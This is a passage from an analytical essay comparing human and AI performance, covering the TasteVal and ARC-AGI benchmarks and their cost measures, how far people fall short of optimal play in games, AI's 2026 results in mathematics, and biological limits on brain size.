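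### TasteVal

RE-Bench's agents had to choose experiments and program them, so their scores mixed the two skills. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) separated these skills in *TasteVal*. The contestant decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a fixed AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight AI research tasks and kept them secret. In a sample task that they published but didn't use, the contestant must find the best 500 million tokens of training text in a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages.

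Each contestant gets one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip, for up to 40 hours of running time within 120 hours overall. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, and used the best attempt on each task as the human standard. They ran each of 20 AI models six times per task.

The main measure compares the chip time the best expert and the model each needed to reach the lower of their two final scores. It divides the expert's time by the model's, so a model that needs 20 hours to match what the expert reached in 40 is twice as efficient. Claude Opus 5.5's ratio was 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differ so much from task to task.

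Opus 5.5's final scores were only 1.14 times the experts', measured from a weak starting solution. The two figures are compatible because the last hours of a long run add little. On Quick's curve, doubling the budget adds 1.5 points, so a rival whose curve is 1.5 points higher needs only half the budget to reach the same score. When the curves are flatter, the same lead in score corresponds to a larger lead in efficiency.

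The choice of measure also affects how fast models appear to improve. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled every 14.6 months throughout, with no significant acceleration. The choice of measure can also change the order of two models. Claude Fable 5.1 was slightly more efficient than GPT-6 Astra (1.72 against 1.60) but had slightly lower final scores (1.09 against 1.13), though both gaps are well within the margins of error.

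Changing the chip budget made much less difference. When Jaffe and Sherburn cut every run off after 5 hours, the models' efficiency ranking still correlated at 0.94 with the 40-hour ranking, and Opus 5.5 stayed between 2.0 and 2.4 at every cut-off from 10 hours up. They saw no clear sign that a longer budget would put the experts back ahead. However, cutting off a finished run is a weaker test than setting a shorter limit, because a contestant who knows they have only 5 hours may plan differently.

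TasteVal limits chip time but not how long a model can think. Opus 5.0 had an efficiency of 0.58 at its low reasoning setting, 0.97 at medium and 1.29 at maximum. By the central estimates, it was behind the best experts at low, level with them at medium and ahead of them at maximum, although the intervals overlap.

Spending isn't capped either. An average run cost $282 with Opus 5.5 and about 32 times as much, $9,123, with a human expert, mostly because Jaffe and Sherburn priced the expert's time at $119 an hour. They plotted scores against spending for four tasks. Opus 5.5 consistently did better than people for less money on those tasks, so METR's two curves never crossed within the budgets tested.

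### Leaderboards that show the cost

Since December 2024, ARC Prize has published costs beside scores for ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle tests that François Chollet began. OpenAI's o3 had just scored 75.7% within the contest's $10,000 limit and 87.5% with a much larger budget. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, ARC Prize responded by making efficiency a required part of every result. Spending more doesn't guarantee a better score. In a 2025 comparison by ARC Prize, o3-pro cost $7.55 per task and scored 4.9%, while the ordinary o3 cost $0.83 and scored 6.5%.

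Cost matters more once scores no longer separate the contestants. In ARC Prize's *Results*, ten entries from June to November 2026 tie at 98.5% on the original test, ARC-AGI-1. On its harder successor, ARC-AGI-2, GPT-6.2 has the best score, 95.8%. Cheap systems have improved as well. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the 2025 competition winner scored 24% at $0.20 per task, and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that the 2026 winner scored 91.25%.

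ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of small video games with no instructions, and it limits a different resource, the number of moves. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, an agent's score on each level is the square of the ratio of human moves to agent moves, capped at 1. An agent that takes 100 moves where a person takes 10 gets 1%. Thinking between moves doesn't lower the score, though it still costs money.

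The cost of running a model can vary in unexpected ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for one model at six reasoning settings and with two *harnesses*, the software that connects a model to the game. The standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The provider's harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories.

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
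|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

The maximum setting was the cheapest with either harness, probably because a model that understands a game sooner wastes fewer moves, and each move adds to the cost. A larger thinking budget can therefore reduce the total cost.

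The harness can also change which model ranks first. With the standard harness, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by 81.2% to 70.3%, according to Faisal. With the providers' own software, Astra scores 100% and Fable 97.7%. A similar dispute arose in July 2026, when OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that models do best when they remember what they have done. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% in the official test, compared with 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, and OpenAI raised Sol's score to 38.3% by preserving its reasoning and condensing old material. That is nearly five times the official score, rather than the three times in the title, so the two scores may come from different sets of games.

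According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet would allow general settings that every customer can use, provided that the tester reports them along with the cost, but would forbid software built for the benchmark. Such software may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks. With a hand-made harness, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

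### Speed, copies and size

A developer with more hardware can run the same mind faster, run more copies of it, or train a larger one. These uses help with different tasks, so the effect of 1,000 times the hardware depends on how it is used and on the task.

Running a mind faster gets the same answers sooner, which helps whenever there is a deadline. A mind running 1,000 times as fast does a year's thinking in under nine hours. The gain is much smaller if the work involves waiting. Suppose a laboratory project takes 90 days of thinking and 10 days for cells to grow. If the thinking is 1,000 times as fast, the project still takes just over 10 days, so the whole project is only about 10 times as fast.

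TasteVal's experiments also take the same chip time no matter how fast the contestant thinks. Only 1.3% of model runs hit the 120-hour limit, so extra speed would mostly have ended the runs earlier. A fast contestant could instead use the waiting time to think more. Jaffe and Sherburn tested this by making Opus 5.0 keep thinking while its experiments ran. It was 1.38 times as efficient as at its ordinary maximum setting and cost 53% more, but the interval for the efficiency ratio was 0.86 to 2.18, so there may have been no gain.

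Copies help most when the work splits into independent pieces, as ballot counting does, and less when each step depends on the result of the previous one. Suppose one of a million lights in a row has broken the circuit, and a test at any point shows whether the fault lies to the left or the right. One tester can halve the range each time and find the fault in 20 rounds. A thousand testers can cut the range into 1,001 parts each round and find the fault in two rounds. With 1,000 times the staff, the search is 10 times as fast and uses about 2,000 tests instead of 20.

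Research has the same structure, so TasteVal's result doesn't directly apply to larger clusters. A longer run gives a researcher more rounds to learn from results, while more chips only allow more experiments in each round. An efficiency of 2 means reaching the same score in half the time on the same chip. We can't infer much from it about whether the researcher could manage with half as many chips.

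Copies also tend to fail on the same problems. If a model fails 30% of the tasks in a suite on every attempt, no number of copies will score above 70%. In Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), one small model solved about 76% of the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, and a group of eight solved about 80%. If eight models each failed 24% of the time independently, all of them would fail on about one task in 90,000. The group still missed about 20%, because the models' failures overlapped or because the group didn't always select the right answer when one of its models found it.

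Training a larger model can help with tasks that the present one fails however often it tries. But larger models need more compute per answer, so the same hardware produces fewer answers in the same time. Suppose a proof is easy to check, a small model finds it in 1% of attempts, and a large model uses ten times as much compute per attempt. Ten attempts by the small model find the proof 9.6% of the time, so one attempt by the large model is a better use of the same compute if it succeeds 20% of the time, but not if it succeeds 5% of the time. Training the large model takes additional compute, which, as with Hex, is worthwhile only if the model will be used enough.

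Some tasks don't require a large model. Cognizant's model has only 75 million parameters, and training it and generating its answers took a little over four hours on a single H100. Its designers built it around the layout of ARC's coloured grids. A ranking by score per dollar on ARC-AGI-1 alone would favour specialised models like this one, but on ARC-AGI-2 it solved only about 17% of tasks, far below the large general models.

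### What is a fair budget for a person?

Hours are a natural limit to set for a person, because everyone has one brain and can't buy a faster one. For a machine, a time limit means little unless the hardware is also stated, since a company can run one copy of a model or 10,000 copies for the same hour. Equal hours may be the right rule for a contest with a deadline, such as finding a fault before an aircraft leaves, but the result then depends on how much hardware the machine's owner could afford as well as how good the machine is.

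Comparing contestants at equal energy use would favour people. ARC Prize paid its human players $115 for a 90-minute session of about nine games, or $12.78 per game, plus $5 for each game completed. It also calculated that the electricity to run a 20-watt brain would cost 0.067 cents per game. The session fee per game is therefore about 19,000 times the electricity cost.

ARC Prize considers the brain's energy a closer match to what an AI uses. But the cost of that energy is hard to accept as a comparison with the price of using a model, which covers chips, buildings, staff and perhaps profit as well as electricity. It would be fairer to compare the brain's energy with the model's electricity, or the cost of hiring a person with the cost of using a model.

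People still cost less to hire for these games. Even if Astra's $18,817 run had covered all 135 games in ARC-AGI-3, it would have cost $139 per game, about eight times the $17.78 that ARC Prize paid people per completed game. In TasteVal, by contrast, the expert cost 32 times as much as the model. Which contestant is cheaper depends on the task and on whether it needs a specialist or a member of the public.

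Money is the right budget for an employer but a poor one for comparing minds, because prices can change while the minds stay the same. In preliminary trials, Jaffe and Sherburn cut what they paid for the contestant model to about a fifth by reusing stored text more efficiently, with no effect on its performance. The hourly figures also leave out most of the education or training that came before the test. A researcher's salary reflects their education only indirectly, and the price of a model's answer reflects only part of the cost of training it.

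Tools are harder to equalise. Most people can't multiply two eight-digit numbers in their heads, but nearly all could do it with paper and enough time. ARC's human players had no scratch pad or code interpreter. Astra could keep notes even in the standard harness, and in another trial it wrote its own maze-solving programs. Its notes might count as a tool that the people should have had too, or as a replacement for memory, since people remember their earlier moves without writing them down.

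In TasteVal, by contrast, the experts could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results, but an AI wrote all their code, so the human standard measures people working with AI. In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the practice scores and the scoring method from Opus 5.0, and its efficiency fell from 1.12 to 0.54. The experts had both, so the lower figure compares contestants with unequal information.

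At the other extreme, an examiner could allow people any tool at all, including the AI they are competing against. The Decoder reports that METR has sketched a third, hypothetical cost curve for people who use AI. Someone who handed the whole task to the AI would do as well as it does, but would also spend some of their own time. Such a contest would measure how much a person adds to the AI, which is useful to an employer but doesn't rank the person against the AI.

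## How far people fall short of the best possible performance

A contest between a person and a machine shows which did better, but not how much better either could have done. Measuring that requires a task for which the best possible performance is known, as it is for a few games.

### Solved games and endgames

In 2007 Jonathan Schaeffer and his team proved that checkers is a draw when neither side makes a mistake. Hiroki Takizawa reported the same result for Othello in 2023.

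The best checkers player was already close to this optimum. Marion Tinsley, who dominated the game for four decades, played 39 games against Schaeffer's program Chinook in 1992, winning four, losing two and drawing 33. They drew six more in 1994 before Tinsley withdrew with cancer, according to *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) by AI Impacts, a group that studies the pace of AI progress. Tinsley therefore avoided defeat in 43 of 45 games, and a draw is the best possible result against a perfect opponent. Chinook wasn't perfect at the time, so a perfect program might have beaten Tinsley more often.

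Game theorists call Schaeffer's result a *weak* solution. It gives each side a way to secure at least a draw from the starting position, but doesn't give the best move in every position that a blunder could produce. AI Impacts points out that a program could still get better at beating weaker players.

Programmers have built tables that give the right move in every chess position with seven or fewer pieces. A correspondence-chess master, commenting on Princeton CITP's blog, suggested testing engines by having them play these positions without the tables, then using the tables to count the moves that spoil the result.

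People have taken a version of this exam. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, the inventor of Belle, challenged the chess grandmaster Walter Browne to win with a queen against a rook, while a computer defended using a complete table of positions. Perfect play would have won the rook within 31 moves. Browne failed to do it in the 50 moves the rules allow. After studying the ending, he tried again and captured the rook on move 50.

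### The highest possible chess rating

Nobody knows the optimum for a whole game of chess, but Ed Felten argued on Princeton CITP's blog that there must be a highest possible rating, which he called the "Rating of God".

Suppose Alice makes a mistake, meaning a move that worsens the result she could have forced, on 1% of her moves, and a game lasts 50 moves for each side. If her mistakes are independent, she plays 0.99^50, or about 61%, of her games without any. A perfect opponent can't outplay her in those games, so she gets half the points from them, averaged over White and Black. Even if she loses all the others, she scores 30%, which puts her only 145 Elo below perfection. (Felten rounded the share of perfect games down to half, which gives a gap of about 200.)

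In general, a player who errs on a fraction e of moves, in games of m moves, trails a perfect opponent by at most

400 × log₁₀(2 / (1 − e)^m − 1) Elo.

| Moves that are mistakes | Games without a mistake | Minimum score against perfect play | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95% | 48% | 17 Elo |
| 1% | 61% | 30% | 145 Elo |
| 5% | 8% | 4% | 559 Elo |
| 10% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 1,035 Elo |

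The argument proves that a ceiling exists, but the estimate of its height depends on measured error rates. Those rates could be too low if they come from games against ordinary opponents, who set easier problems.

The computer scientist Ken Regan studied how often strong chess players and programs err. According to Felten, this research put the ceiling on chess ratings at around 3600. When Felten wrote in 2018, Stockfish was rated around 3400 and AlphaZero perhaps 3500. A player rated 100 Elo points below its opponent is expected to score 36%, so AlphaZero would have been playing more than two-thirds of its games perfectly. Felten expected progress to level off within a few years.

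By July 2020 the best program on the Swedish Chess Computer Association's list had reached a rating of 3558, up from 3529 the year before, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). On another list, CCRL, versions of Stockfish have since passed 3600. That doesn't refute Regan's estimate, because a ceiling estimated for one pool of opponents doesn't apply to another.

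Magnus Carlsen's peak rating of 2882, set in 2014, is the highest any person has reached. If Regan's ceiling applied to human ratings too, Carlsen at that peak would have scored 1.6% against perfect play, or about three draws in 100 games.

Whether that is close to perfect depends on the units. Beginners are rated around 800, so Carlsen had covered 74% of the Elo distance from a beginner to the ceiling. On the ExpElo scale, which predicts the same results, Carlsen had only 1.6% of a perfect player's strength.

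The best human performance can also improve. Carlsen has called AlphaZero a hero, and Bilalic and Vaci (2024), in *Advancing the (Elite) Grandmasters*, use 2.8 million decisions by elite players to argue that AI has improved human chess instead of replacing it. The best players today therefore play as well as they do partly because they have learned from machines.

### Small gaps and enormous ones

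The best possible play on the full Go board is unknown, so results from programs can give only a minimum for how far people fall short of it. AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked player, in May 2017. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) reports that a new version won 89 of 100 games against the one that beat Ke that October. This score corresponds to a lead of 363 Elo, so the version that beat Ke was itself well short of the best possible play.

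The gap is much larger in multiplication. Newman (2025) points out in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At* that a cheap phone can multiply more pairs of 1,000-digit numbers in one second than a person could in a lifetime. Each multiplication involves about a million single-digit products, which would take a person weeks. People can reach the correct answer, but they are slower and less reliable.

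Newman thinks chess is different because it rewards both kinds of skill. Players have to judge complicated patterns, which human brains do fairly well, but they also gain from exploring thousands of lines, which computers do far better. In 1997 Deep Blue needed 480 custom chips to narrowly beat Garry Kasparov.

In some perceptual tasks, people come close to the theoretical limit. Suppose you judge the height of a ridge both by looking at it and by touching it. If the errors are independent and have standard deviations of a and b, the best weighted average of the two estimates has a standard deviation of

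√(1 / (1/a² + 1/b²)).

If sight is typically off by 3 millimetres and touch by 4, the best possible combination gives sight 64% of the weight and touch 36%, and is typically off by 2.4 millimetres. In 2002 Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested how people combine sight and touch, and found that people's combined judgements were about as precise as the best possible combination. People also changed the weights appropriately when the experimenters made the picture harder to see.

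This is the best a mind can do if it has to rely on human eyes and fingers, but a cheap ruler does better. So whether people measure ridges nearly as well as possible depends on whether their senses count as part of the contestant or part of the task.

Being close to the optimum isn't always impressive, as with predicting coin flips. Newman considers a more serious case, in which the world is so complicated that even a planet-sized AI would have to do science one laboratory trial at a time, as people do. He finds this coherent but sees no evidence for it, and he doubts that people are at the limit of anything. Ernst and Banks's result is an exception if the senses are taken as fixed, but it is little evidence about research or planning.

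### How long AI took to cross the human range

Where nobody knows the best possible performance, another way to judge the size of the human range is by how long AI took to cross it. AI Impacts did this for several fields.

| Field | AI reaches beginner level | AI reaches the top human level | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | about 49 |
| Checkers | by 1961 | 1994 | more than 33 |
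| Go | by 1987 | 2017 | more than 30 |
| StarCraft | 1998 | 2018 | about 21 |
| Naming objects in photographs | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |

The dates are rough. The starting point for chess comes from a graph by the roboticist Hans Moravec, who gave no source for it. The end point is the year a program's rating first passed every human player's. Ending with Deep Blue's victory in 1997 instead would make the crossing nine years shorter.

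In StarCraft, a fast-moving strategy game, the end point is DeepMind's victory over a strong professional rather than the world champion. Korzekwa (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft*, adds that the AI compares less well with people if it is limited to giving commands at human speed.

The photograph figure needs even more care. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020) based beginner level on five of the group's own members and friends, who named between 74% and 89% of the pictures correctly. Its standard for trained people was one researcher who had practised on a few hundred images and got 5.1% wrong. People don't train from childhood to name photographs, so this test had no equivalent of a chess grandmaster. AI may have crossed the human range in three years partly because the measured range was narrow.

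In medicine, by contrast, programs that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level and still took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. The time a program takes to cross the human range depends on how much effort and money developers put in, as well as on how much it has to improve.

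In chess, at least, programs improved at about the same rate before and after they passed the best human players. They gained about 43 Elo a year from 1957 to 2006, when Rybka reached 2902, and about 47 a year from then until 2020.

### Is the human range narrow?

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky places the village idiot and Einstein almost side by side on a line of intelligence, far above a chimpanzee, which is far above a mouse. He thinks people tend to picture the two near opposite ends of the line. He therefore expected that AI might take decades to reach the village idiot and then pass Einstein almost immediately.

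AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* disputes this picture. Besides the slow crossings in games, it cites a 1957 study by William Shockley, in which the most productive researchers in a laboratory often produced at least ten times as much as the least productive. In one year of the Putnam, a mathematics contest for university students, a third of the contestants scored zero and one scored 100. But AI Impacts concedes that learning or other skills may explain much of these differences, and that general intelligence may not behave like board games.

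The psychologist David Wechsler found much smaller differences in abilities measured in natural units, such as running speed. In 1935 he reported that the best person in a thousand often exceeds the worst by a factor of only two or three. Output can still vary far more than the abilities behind it. If finishing a paper requires succeeding at six steps, and one researcher is 1.5 times as likely as another to succeed at each, the more capable researcher will finish about 11 times as many papers.

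In *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse*, a post on his blog Slate Star Codex, Scott Alexander considered four explanations that might reconcile Yudkowsky's picture with the history of games.

The first explanation comes from AI Impacts. Harmful mutations constantly enter the human population, and natural selection removes them only gradually. People could therefore differ greatly in ability even though their brains share one design, just as breaking a random part can ruin a machine. This explains why people vary, but Scott Alexander objected that it doesn't explain why the variation is large compared with the gap between a person and a mouse.

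Another possibility is that brains are badly suited to chess. Scott Alexander compares a chess player to a child whose powerful computer runs only the game Minecraft, and who has to build a slow calculator out of Minecraft blocks. Bad players might use their brains in this roundabout way, while good players have learned to use more of the brain's power directly. But driving relies on things that brains do directly, such as recognising and avoiding objects. Self-driving cars also seemed stuck between the worst and best human drivers at the time.

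AI might instead be far better than people at some parts of a task and far worse at others, with an average that happens to fall within the human range. Scott Alexander accepted that this happens, but was surprised that the average lands there so often.

A reader's comment largely explains the coincidence by pointing out that people hold contests with machines only where both sides have a chance. Nobody organises a match between accountants and spreadsheets, because the spreadsheets would easily win, and nobody organised one between politicians and computers in the 1990s, because the computers would easily have lost. If a researcher studies only the fields where people hold contests, AI will seem to spend a long time near human level.

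Scott Alexander's last suggestion was that people really are far beyond other animals, which leaves a wide range between a chimpanzee and Einstein. He imagined a scale on which a mouse scores 10, a chimpanzee 20, the village idiot 50, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. An AI starting from 0 and gaining 4 points a year would reach the chimpanzee after 5 years, the village idiot after 12.5, and Einstein only after 50. He thought this fitted the data, but was shocked by what it implied about people.

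The numbers on that scale are invented, and real measures don't settle the matter. Scott Alexander looked at one that compares brain size with body size, on which mice score 0.5, chimpanzees 2.5 and people 7.5. The step from mouse to chimpanzee is larger as a ratio (5 against 3), but the step from chimpanzee to human is larger as a difference (5 against 2).

The choice of tasks can also make the human range look wide. Almost everyone fails at proving famous conjectures and winning world championships, so on these tasks the average person scores about the same as a chimpanzee and far below the best people. This would be true even if people differed very little in ability. Suppose two people have abilities of 100 and 101 on a scale where a chimpanzee has 20. On a test with a difficulty of 100.5 and a slope of 4, the formula from item response theory gives scores of 12% and 88%. An examiner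 who saw only these scores might conclude that one person was seven times as capable as the other.

Practice widens the range further. Every chess champion was once a beginner with much the same brain, so the 49 years in the table measure the gap between an untrained person and one with a lifetime of training. Yudkowsky's picture is about differences between minds, which the histories of games can't separate from differences in training.

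### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics provides a newer test, with general-purpose models instead of programs built for one game. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) recounts that in July 2025 several models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best high-school students. In June 2026 mathematicians graded AI answers to ten unpublished research problems, and seven received a passing grade from at least one of four systems, according to *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor* (Johnson, 2026). The Riemann hypothesis was resolved that November, 16 months after the Olympiad.

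This looks more like Yudkowsky's picture than the history of chess does. But here too the length of the climb depends on the starting point. A program called the Logic Theorist was already proving theorems from a logic textbook in 1956, and counting from then, machines took 70 years to reach the top of mathematics.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-discussed, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than in the years from 1992 to 2025 combined. The earlier record for a single year was four. Nor had AI mainly looked for counterexamples, which can be easier to find than general proofs. Among the top 300 problems, these made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

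The Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude. Singal reports in *The Strange, Dark Tale Of The Woman Who “Debunked” The Claude-Alpöge Riemann* that the organisations behind Lean and its mathematical library declared full confidence in the proof the next day.

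Several of the 2026 results suggest that existing ideas were enough to solve problems that had defeated the best people for more than a century, but nobody had put those ideas together. The mathematician Roman Sauer had a favourite technique that replaces a geometric shape with an object from another field, ergodic theory. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Sauer describes finding it in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart".

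The Riemann proof also draws on many fields. By file size, 23% of it belongs to arithmetic and algebraic geometry, 18% to representation theory and only 0.5% to analytic number theory, according to SBS's *160년 난제 리만 가설마저 풀어낸 AI…인간 수학자는 번역가로 전락할까* (2026), a South Korean report. These shares are only a rough guide to the ideas the proof needed, because they describe the original 17 million lines of code, which others soon cut to 76,000. Few people master so many fields, so a model that has read widely in all of them has an advantage.

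Some other problems had simply received little attention. The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists problems posed by Paul Erdős. According to Quanta Magazine, Bloom hoped that modern methods would solve the obscure ones, leaving a difficult core that would show the limits of human knowledge. By 19 November 2026, people had solved 340 of the 1,221 listed problems without AI and 72 with its help, according to SBS. Obscurity can't explain why the Riemann hypothesis remained unproved, because many of the best mathematicians had tried to prove it.

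Experts also misjudged how close a proof was. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* records that the forecasting site Metaculus still expected a solution in about 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested "maybe 2050" just 35 days before the announcement. If experts can't tell whether a proof is weeks or decades away, a problem still being open is weak evidence that it is near the limit of what any mind could solve.

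We could learn more about that limit from the failures, but OpenAI hasn't published them. On 6 October 2026, the day it released the Unique Games proof, the company announced 372 results from 4,000 problems it had given its model. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that 63% of the 372 are full solutions and another 27% solve special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it attempted. The other 94% could include some that were slightly too hard for the model and some that no computer will ever solve.

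Mathematics has no known optimum to compare these figures with. Some true statements have no proof from the standard axioms, and the shortest proofs of others may be too long for any computer to store. The results show that people were well short of what was possible, but not by how much.

### How much people contributed

Alpöge and Claude worked on the Riemann proof together. In the announcement, Alpöge describes starting from a simplified version of the problem, where two quite different ideas had worked together, and steering Claude towards a similar situation in the real problem. Claude then took over more and more of the work. For example, the proof chains together transformations called theta lifts, and Claude suggested how long the chain should be. Alpöge writes that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line".

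The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* quotes the mathematician Steven Strogatz, who called the pair "a very skilled AI jockey riding a very fast AI horse". The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a proof but hasn't decided whether Alpöge qualifies, according to the Israeli report *מי יקבל את הפרס על פתרון השערת רימן, המתמטיקאי או ה-AI?* in Globes. The institute's president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from before the age of AI.

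OpenAI's October results involved less guidance. Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, a single agent working from a single prompt produced almost all of them. Each took about as much computing as three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, the total including failures is $1,100 to $11,000 per result. But OpenAI has published the prompts for only ten results, so outsiders can't see how many hints the other prompts contained.

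On the Erdős list the shares are different again. Of the 72 problems solved with AI, SBS credits 18 to AI alone.

Even when nobody guides the search, people have usually posed the problems, invented most of the techniques and written the papers from which the models learned. Human mathematicians also build on their predecessors. The human contribution matters for the comparison mainly because choosing a good question is a separate task from answering it, and counting solved problems doesn't measure it. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* argues that mathematicians develop good conjectures, and the taste to choose among them, by struggling with old ones.

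It doesn't measure explanation either. The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the Riemann proof doesn't answer the question "why?", and James Maynard, a Fields medallist, thinks no person fully understands it yet. In September 2026, 28 Fields medallists warned that using open problems to test AI could close off lines of research without producing new techniques or understanding, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026). AI's lead would be smaller, and perhaps disappear, on a suite that gave most of its weight to explaining proofs rather than only counting them.

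### Fields without a proof checker

Mathematics may suit AI unusually well because a computer can check a proof, which makes repeated attempts useful and lets developers train a model on the results. Yudkowsky expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work for anything that "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI.

Tests outside mathematics are often slow. If a computer needs a minute to check each of 100 candidate proofs, it will find the correct one in under two hours. If each of 100 candidate drugs needs a six-month trial and a laboratory can run one trial at a time, testing them all takes 50 years. A better mind could propose a shorter list, but it would still have to wait for the trials. Defector therefore expects AI's advantage to be smaller in fields that depend less on deduction and more on experiment. It notes that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million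 tokens trying to develop a realistic quantum theory of gravity and failed.

A single failure at quantum gravity proves little, since people have been failing at it for much longer. The argument that a field can advance only as fast as its experiments is stronger, but slow experiments limit people as well. If AI gains little in some field for this reason, people may already be near the best possible performance there.

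Other tasks have no agreed test. Two good judges may disagree about whether a philosophical argument works or whether a company has the right strategy. Skill at proofs also doesn't guarantee skill at tasks that people find easy. For example, otherwise strong models make visual mistakes.

Even in mathematics, a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as someone wrote it in code. In late November 2026, volunteers pooled their AI subscriptions on a website called Left to Solve, which reported 2,616 solved problems within days. According to Tom's Guide's *AI agents reportedly solved more than 2,600 math problems in a weekend*, some of the proofs were valid, but the questions they answered were stated wrongly. Experts can compare a famous conjecture with its coded version line by line, but a goal such as "design a fair tax system" may be harder to state correctly than to satisfy.

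## Arguments from biology and universality about a human ceiling

Contests and open problems show how far people fall short, but only on tasks that someone has tried. Some writers instead try to work out the limit in advance, from how brains are built and evolved or from the theory of computation.

### What stops a brain from getting better

According to Scientific American's *The Physical Limits to Genius*, the human brain makes up 2% of the body's weight but uses 20% of the energy the body burns at rest, and in newborns the share is 65%. Even so, energy alone would allow a much larger brain. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, puts the brain's power use at about 15 watts and cites calculations that heat and blood supply wouldn't stop it growing until it was at least ten times its present size.

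Wiring becomes a problem much sooner. Grey matter holds most of the brain's cell bodies and local circuits, while white matter consists of long fibres, called axons, that connect distant regions. Across monkeys, apes and people, doubling brain volume roughly doubles the grey matter but multiplies the white matter by about 2.4. White matter takes up 9% of a pygmy marmoset's brain and about 35% of a human one. Hofman's formula predicts that white matter would fill about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain, roughly twice the human size.

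Longer axons also mean longer delays. Doubling an axon's width makes its signals only about 40% faster and doubles the energy it uses. An axon twice as long would therefore have to be about four times as wide to deliver its signals in the same time, and it would take up 32 times the volume.

Smaller parts would shorten the distances, but they are noisier. An axon carries a signal by opening channels that let charged atoms through, and heat sometimes opens a channel at random. In a very thin axon, one such opening can set off a false signal. The neuroscientist Simon Laughlin told Scientific American that axons become impossibly noisy at a width of about 150 to 200 nanometres. The brain's thinnest axons probably already produce about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would produce more than 100.

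Hofman argues that a brain built on the primate plan would reach its greatest processing power at about 3,500 cubic centimetres, or 2.5 times the size of a human brain. In his model, any further growth of the cortex and its wiring would shrink the rest of the brain.

On these figures, people have not reached the limit. A human brain weighs about 3.2 times as much as a chimpanzee's, so growing by a further factor of 2.5 would be nearly as large a step. The gain would probably be smaller, because processing power levels off as it nears its peak. The model also extrapolates primate trends far beyond the largest existing primate brain, and it is based on brain anatomy rather than ability.

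Better design can matter more than size. The human brain packs 86 billion neurons into 1.4 kilograms, while a rodent brain scaled up in the usual rodent pattern to the same number of neurons would weigh 45 kilograms. *Biology, geometry and information* (2021) notes that birds' brains are organised differently from mammals' and are much lighter, yet can support comparable intelligence. Hofman's peak therefore applies to one of several brain designs that have evolved.

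### Whether computers face the same limits

Every physical computer has to deal with wiring, delay, heat and noise. When a transistor's features shrink below about 10 nanometres, a single stray boron atom can make it behave unpredictably, much as one stray ion channel can in an axon. But engineers can start again with a new material or layout, while evolution has to modify what already exists.

Brains and computers also have very different limits on signal speed. Nerve signals travel at no more than 120 metres a second, and signals between machines at close to the speed of light, according to Korteling, van de Boer-Visschedijk and colleagues (2021), in *Human- versus Artificial Intelligence*. The fastest axons take one to five milliseconds to carry a signal across the cortex. Light travels 300 kilometres in one millisecond, so a computer the size of a small country could send a signal from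 one side to the other about as quickly as a brain does.

Delay still matters to such a computer, because its chips also work much faster than neurons. If a chip takes a step every billionth of a second, light travels only 30 centimetres between steps, so distant parts of the machine must wait many steps for each other's results.

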